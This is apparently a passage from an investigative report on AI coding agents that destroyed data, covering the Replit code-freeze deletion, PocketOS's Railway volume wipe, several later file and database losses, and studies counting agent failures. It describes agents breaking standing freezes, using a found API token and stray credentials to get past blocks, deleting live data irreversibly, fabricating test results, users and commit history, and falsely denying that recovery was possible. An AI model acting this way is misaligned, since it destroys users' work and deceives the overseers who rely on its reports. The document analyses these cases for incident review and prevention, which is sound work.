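The documentation for Drizzle, which helps programs manage their databases, makes the explanation even less likely. A Drizzle project has a schema file that describes the tables the database should contain. The push command compares the schema with the structure of the actual database and changes the database wherever they differ. This can destroy data, for instance if the schema no longer includes a table that the database still has. The "force" option accepts all such losses automatically. But if the command finds no differences, it has nothing to change. It also compares only the structure, so it could report "No changes detected" whether the tables held records for 1,206 people or none.

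According to PC Gamer, the agent also told Lemkin that its command had dropped the existing tables and replaced them with empty ones. A push might do that after a schema change, but not when it has detected no changes, so the two statements cannot both describe a single ordinary run of the command.

The agent may have reported the events in the wrong order. It might have run the command once, wiping the tables, then found them empty and run it again, in which case the reassuring message came from the second run. This project's version of the command might also have done more than a standard push, because `npm run db:push` runs whatever a project has stored under that name. Or the agent may have emptied the database with another command that its messages never mentioned. The public evidence doesn't strongly favour any of these explanations. Masad's post attributes the deletion to the agent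 "in development" but doesn't name a command.

It is also unclear whether Lemkin was present when the database was deleted. In one post he threatened "hell to pay" if Replit had deleted it "between my last session and now", and Fast Company reported that he returned to the project to find the records gone. But the agent later wrote that he had "immediately" told it "No" and "Stop", and that by then it was too late. Both accounts could be true if the records vanished while he was away and he then watched the agent run a command that made no difference. That would also explain why the database looked empty before the command ran, but it is a guess.

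The agent's best-known admission adds little to the record. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the whole database "without permission during a code and action freeze". The agent said yes and repeated his wording almost exactly, so a reviewer who quotes the answer should include the question.

Even so, the agent very probably did delete the data. Masad said so publicly, although it embarrassed his company, and Replit could check its own systems. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent when it told him it had deleted the database, and that he would have found that "it was wrong". He more likely meant that the data could be recovered than that it was never deleted, because Masad had confirmed the deletion by then and Lemkin had already restored the data.

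### The rollback that worked

Lemkin asked the agent whether a rollback could restore the data. A rollback returns a project to an earlier saved state, which Replit calls a checkpoint. The agent answered that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Heise reports that the agent also denied having any automatic backups. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and on 18 July he posted that it had worked.

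Replit's own documentation contradicted the agent. According to the quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, a rollback also reverses "any database changes". Masad explained that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", TechTarget reports. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that Replit also attributed the false claim to hallucination, a model's tendency to state invented things as fact. These explanations are compatible, since a model without the right documents is more likely to make up an answer, and neither requires the agent to have been hiding anything.

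Fortune and Gil credit Lemkin with restoring the data, while Fast Company credits Replit. Lemkin's post, the earliest account and the only first-hand one, describes Replit's ordinary rollback feature, so Lemkin probably used that feature to start the restoration. None of the reports gives a count of the records afterwards. SaaStr's article calls the recovery successful, which is the best available evidence that it was complete.

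Heise also reports that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, but SaaStr's article says the deletion came after more than 100 hours of vibe coding. If the rollback restored the project, most of that work should have survived, so the figure more likely refers to the time he had put in.

### Invented people and eleven warnings

In a popular version of the story, the agent deleted the database and then invented about 4,000 people to hide the deletion. *Oopsie, Replit AI deletes massive amounts of code and data*, from the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs, gives this version. Geeks Around Globe also says the agent created fake users after the deletion so that everything would look normal. Neither quotes a post or screenshot showing this order of events.

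The better evidence suggests that the agent invented the people before it deleted the database. Gil's day-by-day account has them in the database by day four. A PCMag report, excerpted by Gondola, also places the fake algorithm a few days before the deletion. The Register mentions the 4,000 fictional people among "other errors" that Lemkin described in a video, and does not connect them with a cover-up. SaaStr's article accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion but never mentions fake people, an odd omission if they were part of the concealment. The agent's messages about the loss refer to "real executives", a natural phrase if fake ones had already come up.

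The 4,000 records are harder to date. In the video, Lemkin spoke of "a weekend of vibe hacking", which could mean 12 and 13 July, the weekend that ended on day four, or the weekend after the deletion. A reviewer can be reasonably confident that the agent was inventing people before the deletion, and the 4,000 records probably belong to that period. An incident report should leave out the claim that the agent invented them to cover up the deletion, unless a message turns up to support it.

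Lemkin accused the agent of hiding the deletion, writing in his thread that it "hid and lied about it" and that it had falsely reported passing unit tests. The false test reports could have concealed the loss, but the agent had already been misreporting tests earlier that day, before the database was deleted, and may just have continued doing so.

The reported subject of the eleven warnings has also changed in retellings. Lemkin said in the video that he had told the agent "eleven times in ALL CAPS not to do this". The Register places the quote straight after mentioning the fictional people, so "this" seems to mean inventing data. SaaStr's article instead links the warnings to unauthorised code changes during freezes. Leo's Lightbulbs describes them as eleven orders not to touch the production database.

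That last version has the weakest support, because it comes from a second-hand newsletter account and conflicts with both accounts from Lemkin's side. The other two are harder to choose between. The video is in Lemkin's own words, but "this" is vague and The Register may have placed the quotation next to the wrong complaint. SaaStr's article is explicit, but it came later and refers to Lemkin in the third person, so someone else may have written it. None of the reports quotes the warnings, so a reviewer should record that Lemkin says he gave eleven and leave their subject open. Even without them, the directive in `replit.md` was clear enough to support the charge that the agent ignored the freeze.

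### Masad's remedies

Masad's most important change was to separate the development database from the production one. heise reports that Replit tested the change in a beta version and planned to extend it to all users within weeks. With the two separated, a mistaken command during development damages only the development copy. This protection works even if the agent ignores every instruction, unlike a freeze that exists only as a written instruction.

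Some risk remains when a user publishes the app. According to Replit's *Development and production*, publishing applies any structural changes made with the agent to the production database, including deleted columns and tables. If the agent deletes a table during development and the user publishes without noticing, the live table could be deleted too. But the user now has to publish before that can happen, which gives them a chance to check the changes.

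The planning-only mode became Plan Mode, in which the user and the agent can discuss the project without changing its code. In its article, SaaStr welcomed the idea because Lemkin could have kept asking questions during his freeze, but doubted that it would truly enforce one. The doubt seems fair, because Plan Mode protects a project only while it is switched on. If a user returns to Build mode, the default, and types an order to freeze the code, the freeze again depends on the agent following a written instruction.

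Replit already had a way to restore a project, which Masad described as a "one-click restore" in case the agent made a mistake. He also promised to make the agent search Replit's documentation, which should make it less likely to deny that the feature exists. Replit's *Data recovery* describes how rolling back to a checkpoint now restores the development database along with the code. Paid plans include scheduled backups.

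Lemkin called the changes "mega improvements". On 22 July he was still using Replit, though he warned others to find out exactly what data an agent can touch, "because they will touch it".

### The promised postmortem

Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and "a postmortem to determine exactly what happened". Replit does not appear to have published one. *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, a Replit post of about 600 words, is the closest thing. It presents the new features and mentions Lemkin's case as the kind of accident they should prevent. Masad also spoke to Fast Company for an article billed as telling "what really happened", but an interview cannot replace a dated list of commands and their results.

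Replit probably had what it needed to reconstruct the deletion properly. According to its quick-start guide, a rollback reversed both the database changes and the agent's conversation, so the checkpoints must have preserved enough to restore both. An investigator could compare the last checkpoint that contained the records with the first that didn't to find roughly when they disappeared, and then probably identify which of the commands the agent ran in between removed them. Anyone investigating a similar incident should ask the vendor for its checkpoints early, before it routinely deletes them.

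### What survives of the escalation charge

The best-supported of the test's four parts is that the harm lay outside the task. Lemkin had ordered a halt to all changes, and Masad called the deletion "unacceptable". Their agreement is strong evidence because the customer and the vendor had opposite interests in the dispute.

It is less clear whether the deletion extended the agent's reach. Wiping a whole database goes well beyond editing code, and Masad's statement supports that much. But the agent had already been breaking freezes for days and writing fake entries to the database since the first week, so the new element was the scale of the destruction. Lemkin quickly reversed even that, though the agent had told him he could not.

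The only evidence of an obstacle is the agent's own messages about empty queries, which do not explain what it was trying to do at the time. An empty result is not necessarily an obstacle, since it may surprise an agent without stopping it. Lemkin reported that a batch job had failed, but he described this as how he discovered the deletion, which would mean the job failed afterwards. No report describes repeated attempts at a blocked step.

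The agent's own account is also the only evidence that the obstacle led to the deletion, and its statement that it "panicked" is poor evidence of why it acted. If the database was already empty when the agent queried it, the empty results were an effect of the deletion and cannot have caused it.

The public record therefore supports the claim that Replit's agent deleted live data against a standing instruction, but not the claim that it escalated after a failure. Replit's logs could support the second claim if they showed that the records still existed when the queries came back empty, and that the agent then wiped the tables while trying to fix the problem.

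## Separating escalation from a single mistaken command: four later incidents

In four later incidents, agents wiped a company's database, a folder of experiments, the tables of a personal project and some 48,000 files of a working codebase. As with the Replit deletion, it is unclear in most of them whether a failure led to the deletion. Only the company's case, PocketOS, clearly meets the four-part test. In the other three, the harm came mainly from the agent's false belief about the state of its files or databases.

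### PocketOS: a login problem and a borrowed token

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a code editor whose built-in agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The main account of the incident is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post on X by the company's founder, Jer Crane. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its version in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

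Crane describes these steps:

1. The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes.
2. It met a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details did not agree.
3. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a block of storage at Railway that holds a database's files.
4. It looked for an API token, which works as a password for programs, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
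5. It used the token to send Railway a single request to delete the volume. The volume held the production database, and the backups went with it.

Some news reports differ from this account in ways that would change the conclusion. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS used the agent "against live infrastructure", with production-level access. If so, the agent only used access it already had. But Crane says the task was in staging, and Abdelwahab agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine. Crane blamed Railway for much of the damage, so their agreement on this point makes it somewhat more credible.

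The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, dates the deletion to 24 April on its *Railway API* page. This matches Crane's post, which said the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon" and which Leib (2026) dates to 25 April in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

Mismatched login details blocked the agent. Crane doesn't explain which details disagreed, or whether the agent tried a less destructive repair first. Deleting the volume may have made some sense as a repair, because a database often stores its passwords alongside its data, and an empty volume might have accepted new ones. This is a guess, since nobody has published the agent's reasoning from before the deletion.

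The token is better documented. PocketOS had created it to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services. According to Crane, Railway didn't warn that the same token could delete volumes, and Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab contradicts part of this, saying that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but that PocketOS's token could reach the whole account, the widest access available. Abdelwahab concedes that the right choice wasn't obvious and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

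Abdelwahab's list answers the complaint about limiting tokens by environment, but not the one about limiting them by operation. Railway could limit what a third-party app may do on a user's behalf, but none of the ordinary tokens on the list is restricted to one kind of action. PocketOS probably needed access to its production environment to manage its domains, so a token limited to that environment might still have let the agent delete the production database. A token that could only change domains would have prevented the agent from deleting it.

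### The rules the PocketOS agent broke

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. It also quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them.

A request to delete a Railway volume isn't a git command, so the agent broke the purpose of that rule but not its wording. The agent also quoted a rule against guessing, written in capitals with a swear word, which applies more directly to what it did. Crane writes that the agent listed the safety rules it had been given and admitted to violating every one. But one of the violations it listed was failing to read Railway's documentation, and nothing in the post shows that any rule required it to do so. Crane describes the quoted rules only as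 "consistent with" Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own. A reviewer would need the original files to know which rules applied.

Even without them, the incident meets all four parts of the test. To get past a login problem in staging, the agent took a credential meant for another purpose and used it on the hosting company's controls. This went far beyond work on a test copy, and Crane had not asked for any deletion.

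The evidence is stronger for some parts of this account than for others. Abdelwahab confirms the exact command, the token and its account-wide access, and because Railway ran the system that received the request, this is close to log evidence of what the agent could do. The evidence for the mismatch and its connection to the deletion comes from Crane's account and the agent's later explanation. Abdelwahab also writes that the agent saw deletion as a step towards fixing something else, but Railway could presumably see only the request, so this probably repeats Crane. The claim that the agent escalated is therefore only as well supported as a witness report. Crane could strengthen the evidence by publishing the Cursor session, including the text of the mismatch error and the commands the agent used to find the token.

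The session would also show how long all this took. Crane's figure of nine seconds covers only the deletion. Neither account gives the time between the mismatch and the request, which is the period that matters for monitoring.

### Recovering the PocketOS data

Many people know the case from Crane's first post, whose account of the damage is out of date. Crane wrote it more than 30 hours after the deletion, when the most recent backup PocketOS could recover was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of PocketOS's newer customers were still paying for the service but had no account in the restored database.

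Railway then recovered the data. Crane announced this in a post on 27 April, which Tom's Hardware reproduces, and Leib reports that both companies confirmed it. The backups had seemed lost because the agent's request used an old route into Railway's system that deleted a volume's backups along with the volume. Crane quotes a warning about this from Railway's documentation. But Railway also kept copies at another site in case of disasters such as hardware failure, and Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS got all its data back.

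A similar loss eleven days earlier involved no escalation. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer reports deleting the wrong volume, which held production data. An employee replied that deletions made this way were immediate and permanent. PocketOS's recovery suggests that customers should not treat such an answer as final. Lemkin was similarly right to try the rollback that Replit's agent had called impossible.

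The kind of deletion also matters. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer whose tables had been dropped from a running database asked for the same recovery. The reply called the two cases "very different scenarios" because Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a whole volume.

### Gemini CLI: the folder that nobody could find

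Gemini CLI is Google's coding agent for the command line. According to the AI Incident Database, on 21 July 2025 it lost files belonging to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at a cybersecurity firm who was experimenting with vibe coding. Gupta told the news site Mashable, in an email quoted by techyteacher0 (2025), that the agent was running Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and move the existing files to a folder called "anuraag_xyz project". The agent ran `mkdir` to create the new folder, then `move` to put the files in it. Gupta could not find the new folder on the desktop, according to the Mashable report excerpted by Slashdot. The agent searched several times and could not find the files either. It then said it had failed "completely and catastrophically" and the `mkdir` command had "likely failed silently".

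In a post about the incident, Gupta developed this guess into a full explanation. If the new folder did not exist, Windows would have renamed each file to the folder's name. Each file would then have overwritten the one before it, leaving only the last. The AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page summarises the incident in this way, and a news article in the database's *Report 6120* also attributes the incident to "a single failed command".

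The explanation is much less certain than these summaries suggest. Gupta reported having "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows commands involved and producing the analysis with the help of AI. So the theory began as one model's guess about its own error, and another model helped fill in the details.

Programmers on the forum Hacker News soon found problems with Gupta's explanation, according to a copy of the discussion on frontpage. One pointed out that the overwriting should have left a single file with the folder's name on the desktop, but the output Gupta published contains no such file. Another wrote that Windows refuses to move several files onto one name and stops with an error. A third believed that Windows would create the missing folder. The last two claims contradict each other, but neither fits Gupta's explanation.

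Other commenters suspected Gemini CLI's restrictions on its agent. The new folder was to be one level above the project, and the agent had said it could work only inside the project folder. The restrictions might have blocked `mkdir`, or the program might have mishandled a move outside the project. Alternatively, the move may have succeeded and the agent then searched in the wrong place, in which case the files may have survived.

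An early command may well have failed unnoticed, but the public discussion does not establish that it did. The AI Incident Database links to a bug report by Gupta that supposedly includes a transcript of the whole session, which should contain any text `mkdir` returned. A reviewer could also spend a few minutes running the same commands on a Windows computer with disposable files to settle what `move` does when its destination is missing.

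Even if Gupta's explanation is right, the case fails the test, because the agent did not notice the failure and was continuing the move Gupta had requested, not responding to an obstacle. The missing files became an obstacle later, when the agent looked for them, but it stayed inside the project folder and told Gupta that its security limits prevented a wider search.

The damage was modest because Gupta had set up a separate folder for these experiments. No report describes a recovery, and according to the AI Incident Database, attempts to reverse the moves reportedly failed.

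A smaller loss described in the same Hacker News discussion fits the test better. A user of GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, wrote that it had botched an edit and mangled a file. Copilot said it would delete the file and recreate it from memory, but it no longer had enough of the original to do so. Unlike Gupta's case, this was an escalation, because Copilot responded to a faulty edit with a deletion that was harder to undo. The evidence is one person's comment, and Copilot's undo feature limited the harm.

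### Claude Opus 5: a live database in a disposable role

No one has reported a failed attempt in the next case. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, a developer let a Claude Opus 5 agent repair the database schema of a personal project and had given it access to the live database, which ran on the hosting service Supabase.

The agent used Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's structure consistent with a program's code. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of that structure. For some comparisons, Prisma needs a shadow database, a scratch copy that it can empty and rebuild. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database as the shadow database, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

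The agent may have run this command because it believed the address belonged to a test database. Or it may have known that the database was live, but not that Prisma would empty any database it is given as the shadow. It is unclear from the summary which mistake the agent made. Clearer names for the two databases would help with the first mistake but not the second.

The schema was already broken, so the fault was the reason for the task rather than an obstacle that arose during it. The agent didn't need to seek new access, because the developer had granted it. The command looks like an inspection, and someone asked to approve it could easily have read "diff" and agreed.

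This verdict could change if the session log shows that Prisma rejected a command for lacking a shadow database address immediately before the fatal command. The agent would then have been responding to an obstacle when it supplied the only address it had, so a reviewer should check the log for that error.

The AI Incident Database lists three reports, but one is the developer's Reddit post and the other two appear to retell it. Its entry dates the incident to 28 July 2026, while one of the retellings places it in early August. The developer complained on Reddit that the agent had wiped the database within ten minutes, and that older models had never done so. One project is too little evidence to compare models, particularly as the developer did not say in the post whether the older ones had the same access.

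### Claude Code: 48,000 files behind 614 links

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Anthropic's Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*, so the details now come from reports by people who read it. The most precise is Antipov's (2026) Russian-language article, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*.

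The developer asked the agent to update a mirror, or second copy, of the project. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place. It wrote its own script to delete the old copy, a detail that *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* also reports.

The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. These led to the working project. The new script treated them as folders, followed them and deleted what it found there, but left the junctions themselves intact.

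The script's log recorded 55,550 deleted files, about 540 a second. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The developer identified the remaining 48,218 as live files, although nobody has independently confirmed the loss. The script also damaged the folder that held the project's git history, so the developer could not use that history to restore the files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes it as unrecoverable. The developer admitted having no up-to-date copy on another machine.

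When the script had finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read, then admitted the damage in the words that Fadilpašić (2026) uses as a headline, *'I broke something'*. Abdelwahab writes that an agent that makes a mistake "tends to keep going", sometimes making things worse as it tries to fix the first error. This agent apparently stopped and reported the damage instead.

This case is harder to judge than Gupta's because it starts the way an escalation would. The existing script could not do the job, so the agent wrote another. Deleting a folder is also harder to undo than updating one. But the folder was a copy, and replacing an old copy is a normal way to refresh it.

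Accounts differ on what the developer asked for. Antipov describes a request to update the mirror, while SC Media UK describes a job that involved rebuilding a testing environment. If the developer asked for a rebuild, removing the old version was probably part of the task. If the developer asked only for an update, the agent chose a more destructive method than requested. The original post is gone, so outsiders cannot check the wording.

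In either case, the agent does not seem to have meant to touch the live files. The deletion reached much further than the earlier script did because the agent overlooked what the junctions were.

### If the agent's belief had been true

The table applies the test to each case. "None reported" means only that no public account describes one.

| Incident | Obstacle | Response | Widening of reach | Limit broken | Verdict |
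|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Credential mismatch in staging | Found a token and deleted a volume | From a test copy to the host's controls | By the agent's account, rules against guessing and unrequested destructive commands | Escalation, with a false belief that made it worse |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | None that the agent noticed before the loss | None; it continued with the requested move | None | None reported | Mistaken command, cause unproven |
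| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | None reported | None reported | None; the developer had granted access | None reported | Mistaken command |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | Existing script could not update the copy | Wrote a script to delete the copy | Small in intention, large in effect | None reported | Borderline; the harm came from a false belief |

To separate the two kinds of failure, a reviewer can ask whether the same commands would have done harm if the agent had been right about the system. If `mkdir` had created Gupta's folder, the files would have moved there as requested. If the Opus 5 agent had supplied the address of a scratch database, Prisma would have emptied that database and printed a comparison. If the mirror had contained no junctions, Claude Code would have deleted an old copy and built a new one. In each case, the commands would have done little or no harm.

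In the PocketOS case, by contrast, the agent would have escalated even if its belief had been correct. If the volume had belonged only to staging, as the agent believed, the production data would have survived, and Crane might never have written about the incident. But the agent would still have searched unrelated files for a credential, used it for something its owner had not intended, and deleted storage without asking. The false belief had no effect until the escalation was complete, and then it determined how much damage the escalation did.

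The size of the loss is therefore a poor guide to what went wrong. A delete command has the same effect whether the agent was trying to get around an obstacle or mistook one folder for another. The clearest escalation among these four incidents was also the only incident after which a customer reportedly recovered everything.

Other companies' models have made the same kind of mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), explained a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. Most often, the model had tried to redirect `$HOME`, a setting that normally points to the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake" and said it mostly happened when the agent had full access and no sandbox. His description includes no preceding failure, so it is not evidence of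 escalation.

### Why the remedies differ

To prevent another incident like the one at PocketOS, developers need to change what an agent can do when it gets stuck. They can keep access tokens out of files the agent can read and give each token only the permissions its job requires. They can also give the agent an accepted way to stop and report the problem. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, this option sharply reduced cheating by some models.

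None of this would have helped Gupta. An instruction to stop when blocked would not have applied, because the agent had not detected that it was stuck. A rule against destructive commands might not have worked either, because an agent can follow such a rule only if it identifies the command as destructive. The agent treated what it was doing as moving files, just as the Opus 5 agent treated what it was doing as comparing two versions of a schema.

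Checking the facts just before a risky step can prevent an agent from acting on a false belief. After creating a folder, the agent or its harness can confirm that the folder exists before moving anything into it. A deletion script can resolve each path and refuse to follow a link out of the folder it is clearing. A database tool can refuse to use the live database's address for its scratch copy. It is better to build these checks into the tools than to rely on the agent to remember them, because an agent that is already confident of the answer has little reason to check.

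Human approval is better at catching escalation than at catching commands based on a false belief. A person who saw a request to delete a Railway volume during a routine staging task would have had good reason to object. To catch the mistake in the `prisma migrate diff` command, the person approving it would have needed to notice that one address in a long command was wrong.

Antipov points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not run on Windows without WSL2, a system for running Linux inside Windows. Even a working sandbox protects only what is outside its permitted area. If the mirror and the live project had both been inside that area, the script could still have followed the junctions from one to the other.

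PocketOS needed both kinds of remedy. In its explanation, the agent mostly blamed its own failure to verify, which suggests adding a check on which environment a volume belongs to. That check would have saved the database, but the agent could still have used any token it found.

Backups that the agent cannot reach help whether the data was lost through escalation or a single mistaken command. Railway recovered PocketOS's database from copies at another site, but the developer who lost 48,000 files had kept the project's history on the same disk, where the script could reach it. Railway has also changed its system so that deletions through the old route take effect only after 48 hours, as deletions in its web dashboard already did. Customers can now undo a deletion if they notice it within that time.

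## Judging how common the pattern is from collections of incidents

The incidents described so far became public because the damage was dramatic or because someone chose to write about it. They show what agents can do after a failure, but not how often they do it. Several groups have collected large numbers of failures, and their figures seem to conflict. In one collection almost 60% of the failures were serious, while in another fewer than one in a thousand did damage that was hard to reverse. The difference comes mostly from how each group found its cases. None of the groups counted escalation after failure, so their studies don't provide a rate for it.

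### How 16,586 issues became 547 failures

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched the GitHub issue trackers of 13 coding models and tools for reports of unintended harm in ordinary use, with no attacker involved. Three language models voted on all 16,586 issues and kept 789. The first author and two other annotators then read those by hand and kept 547 failures, after removing setup errors, feature requests that users had framed as safety concerns, and bugs with no effect on a working system.

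To sort the issues, the first author listed failure types from earlier research and added to the list while reading 118 of the issues. The other two annotators practised on 100 issues, then labelled sets of 30 and 39 on their own. Their agreement with the first author was 0.93 and 1.00 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The three then labelled the rest and discussed disagreements until they were resolved.

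Those are very high scores, although they cover only 69 issues. They show that the annotators applied the categories consistently, but the annotators all read the same user's account of each issue, so their agreement is not evidence that the accounts were accurate.

The most common label, on 221 issues (40.4%), is for breaking an explicit instruction. Destructive operations, such as deleting code or data without permission, appear in 134 issues (24.5%), and agents bypass their authorization in 100 (18.3%). These figures overlap because one issue can have several labels. The authorization label covers agents that broke out of a restricted folder, but Al Hasan and Biswas also describe it as including commands that an agent ran without the user's approval, which may not have required getting past any technical barrier.

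They rated 176 failures high and 150 critical on a five-point scale of severity, 326 in all. That total includes failures that weren't escalations and leaves out some that resemble them. In one of their examples of critical harm, nothing had blocked the agent, but it set up an expensive cloud database for 35 megabytes of data, which the developer discovered six months later from a $2,400 bill. In an example they rated only medium, an agent got rid of type errors by commenting out the code that checked the data, which is much closer to the deleted test in the shipping example.

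### What agents did when they could not fix a bug

More than 65% of the 547 failures happened while the agent was fixing a bug or setting up and configuring software. For each failure, annotators recorded what the user had asked for and what the agent did. They recorded 155 unauthorized modifications, 76 cases of "deception" and 60 of "fabrication" during bug fixing. Deception means claiming to have done something without evidence of having done it, and fabrication means also producing false evidence, such as a made-up test log. Neither label is meant to describe the model's intentions. Setup and configuration work produced another 155 unauthorized modifications, 47 deletions and 32 leaks of sensitive data.

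Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that agents unable to fix a bug tended to change the environment or claim success instead of stopping. This is their most relevant finding on escalation, but their counts cannot fully support it. An agent that stops and asks for help gives its user nothing to complain about, so it would not appear in a collection of safety failures. The 547 issues could look the same even if 99 out of every 100 stuck agents stopped safely.

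The counts also link each behaviour to a type of task rather than to a failure during the task. An agent fixing a bug may change a forbidden file on its first attempt. In one of the issues, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to only add new code, but it changed a configuration file and later claimed to have undone the change. The developer's account mentions no failed attempt before the edit.

The category closest to escalation is "evasive repair", which means hiding an error or failing test instead of correcting its cause. The annotators gave that label to 13 issues, or 2% of the reported failures. When they listed probable causes, they attributed 122 failures, or 22%, to "reward exploitation", their term for reward hacking. An estimate of how common this kind of behaviour is therefore depends on whether one counts what agents did or what the annotators inferred about why they did it.

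According to the counts, unauthorized changes and false claims of success are both frequent among reported bug-fixing failures. A reviewer investigating one should look for the other by comparing the agent's closing message with the files it changed.

### Three of the issues as sequences

Whether an incident meets the four-part test depends on the order of events, which a category label doesn't show. Three of the issues that Al Hasan and Biswas describe in detail show how much of that order a user's report can preserve.

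In issue #6787, the agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 lines that did not work during an eight-hour debugging session, and the whole system failed. The user reported that this had "compromised" 23 days of work. Al Hasan and Biswas make the stronger claim, in their table of examples, that it destroyed that work. If the user had saved earlier versions, most of the work may have been recoverable.

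Those totals fit two different sequences. The agent might have tried several small repairs, failed, and then removed large parts of the program, which would be escalation. Or it might have replaced working code with bad code from the first hour, without ever changing its approach. A dated list of the edits would show which happened. Judging from the issue, the agent had probably hit an obstacle, since it was debugging, and it probably deleted more than the user wanted.

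In issue #7268, the user told the agent to keep the existing design of the program's data collector. The agent rewrote it anyway, and the program then crashed. To explain the crash, the agent invented a commit history, the record of who changed the project and when. It later admitted, "I kept trying different fixes without understanding the root cause", and said it had tried to blame the user.

The forbidden rewrite came before the crash, so it was simply a breach of an instruction. Only the invented history could count as escalation. The published description leaves unclear whether the agent described commits that did not exist or wrote false ones into the project. Either would mislead the user, but false commits would also damage the evidence that a later reviewer needs. The only evidence of the repeated fixes is the agent's admission, which does not establish whether they came before or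 after the invented history.

Issue #9637 fits the test best. The user asked an agent to debug an endpoint (an address at which a program accepts requests) that was returning an authorization error. The agent searched the user's machine for credentials, found some in the file `.env.server`, and put them into a command that sent a request to the endpoint. It could have asked the user for a test credential instead.

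The agent used someone's credentials to get past an authorization error. As at PocketOS, it went from the program it was working on to secrets the user had not offered. How far it reached depends on where the file was. Reading a file inside the project is a smaller step than searching the rest of the machine, though neither gives the agent permission to use the contents.

Al Hasan and Biswas write that the secrets ended up in external logs. The person who filed the issue complained to Anthropic in its title that Claude Code leaks secrets "to your servers". A model running on a company's servers must receive the text of any file its agent reads, so the secrets would have left the machine as soon as the agent read them, even if it had never sent the request.

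### What ordinary sessions look like

People seldom write to a software company about a session that went fine. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided part of this problem by starting with whole sessions. They gathered 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code projects, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. The developers had saved their chat histories in public projects or opted in to a service that published them. Some used an agent in a code editor, and others used one from the command line.

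Tang and colleagues looked for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes. In a second pass it rejected almost half of them, for example because the developer had never complained or because the claim depended on something missing from the log. Two human experts checked a sample of 200 from the remaining 16,118 and judged 93% of the sample genuine.

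The agent broke a developer's constraint in 38% of the episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, and gave a false account of its own work in 23%. These labels can overlap. In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or trust. The agent did damage that was easy to reverse in another 8.4%, and damage that was hard to reverse in 11 episodes.

The total number of sessions is known, so these counts give rough rates of one damaging episode for every 15 sessions and one that was hard to reverse for about every 1,900. A single session can contain several episodes, so the share of sessions with a damaging episode may be lower than one in 15.

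The two studies are compatible, although these rates look far milder than the GitHub figures. The GitHub collection leaves out most minor problems, while the session logs include everyday irritations. A developer may type "no, not that" dozens of times in a week without considering any of it worth a public report.

The figure of 11 is much less certain than it looks. In a sample checked by experts, GPT-5.4's severity labels matched the experts' judgement only 64% of the time. Tang and colleagues also repeated the whole process on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, and report that with both models, fewer than 2% of episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. But 2% of 16,118 episodes would be more than 300. The evidence supports the claim that such damage was rare in these sessions, but not the exact count of 11.

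Some damage is also missing from the logs. The method cannot detect file damage that a developer repairs by hand without mentioning it, and a company whose agent has wiped a customer database may be reluctant to publish the session.

Agents broke constraints in 49% of episodes on the command line, where people tend to hand over larger pieces of work, and in 32% of those in code editors. Damage by command-line agents was also more likely to affect something outside the project, such as a cloud service (7.8% against 1.6%). In the minority of episodes where the logs show how the problem ended, the developer usually had to object before the agent fixed it. The low rate of lasting damage may therefore be due in large part to people watching, so it is unwise to apply it to an agent that runs overnight.

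In one of the episodes with lasting damage, a developer wanted customers to be able to log in without passwords. The agent edited the project's files for Terraform, a tool that changes cloud services to match a written description. According to the developer, the change replaced the store of user accounts and destroyed its data. The agent then prepared another change that would have deleted the store again, and an error message alerted the developer. The agent wrote, "I need to STOP touching the User Pool configuration entirely".

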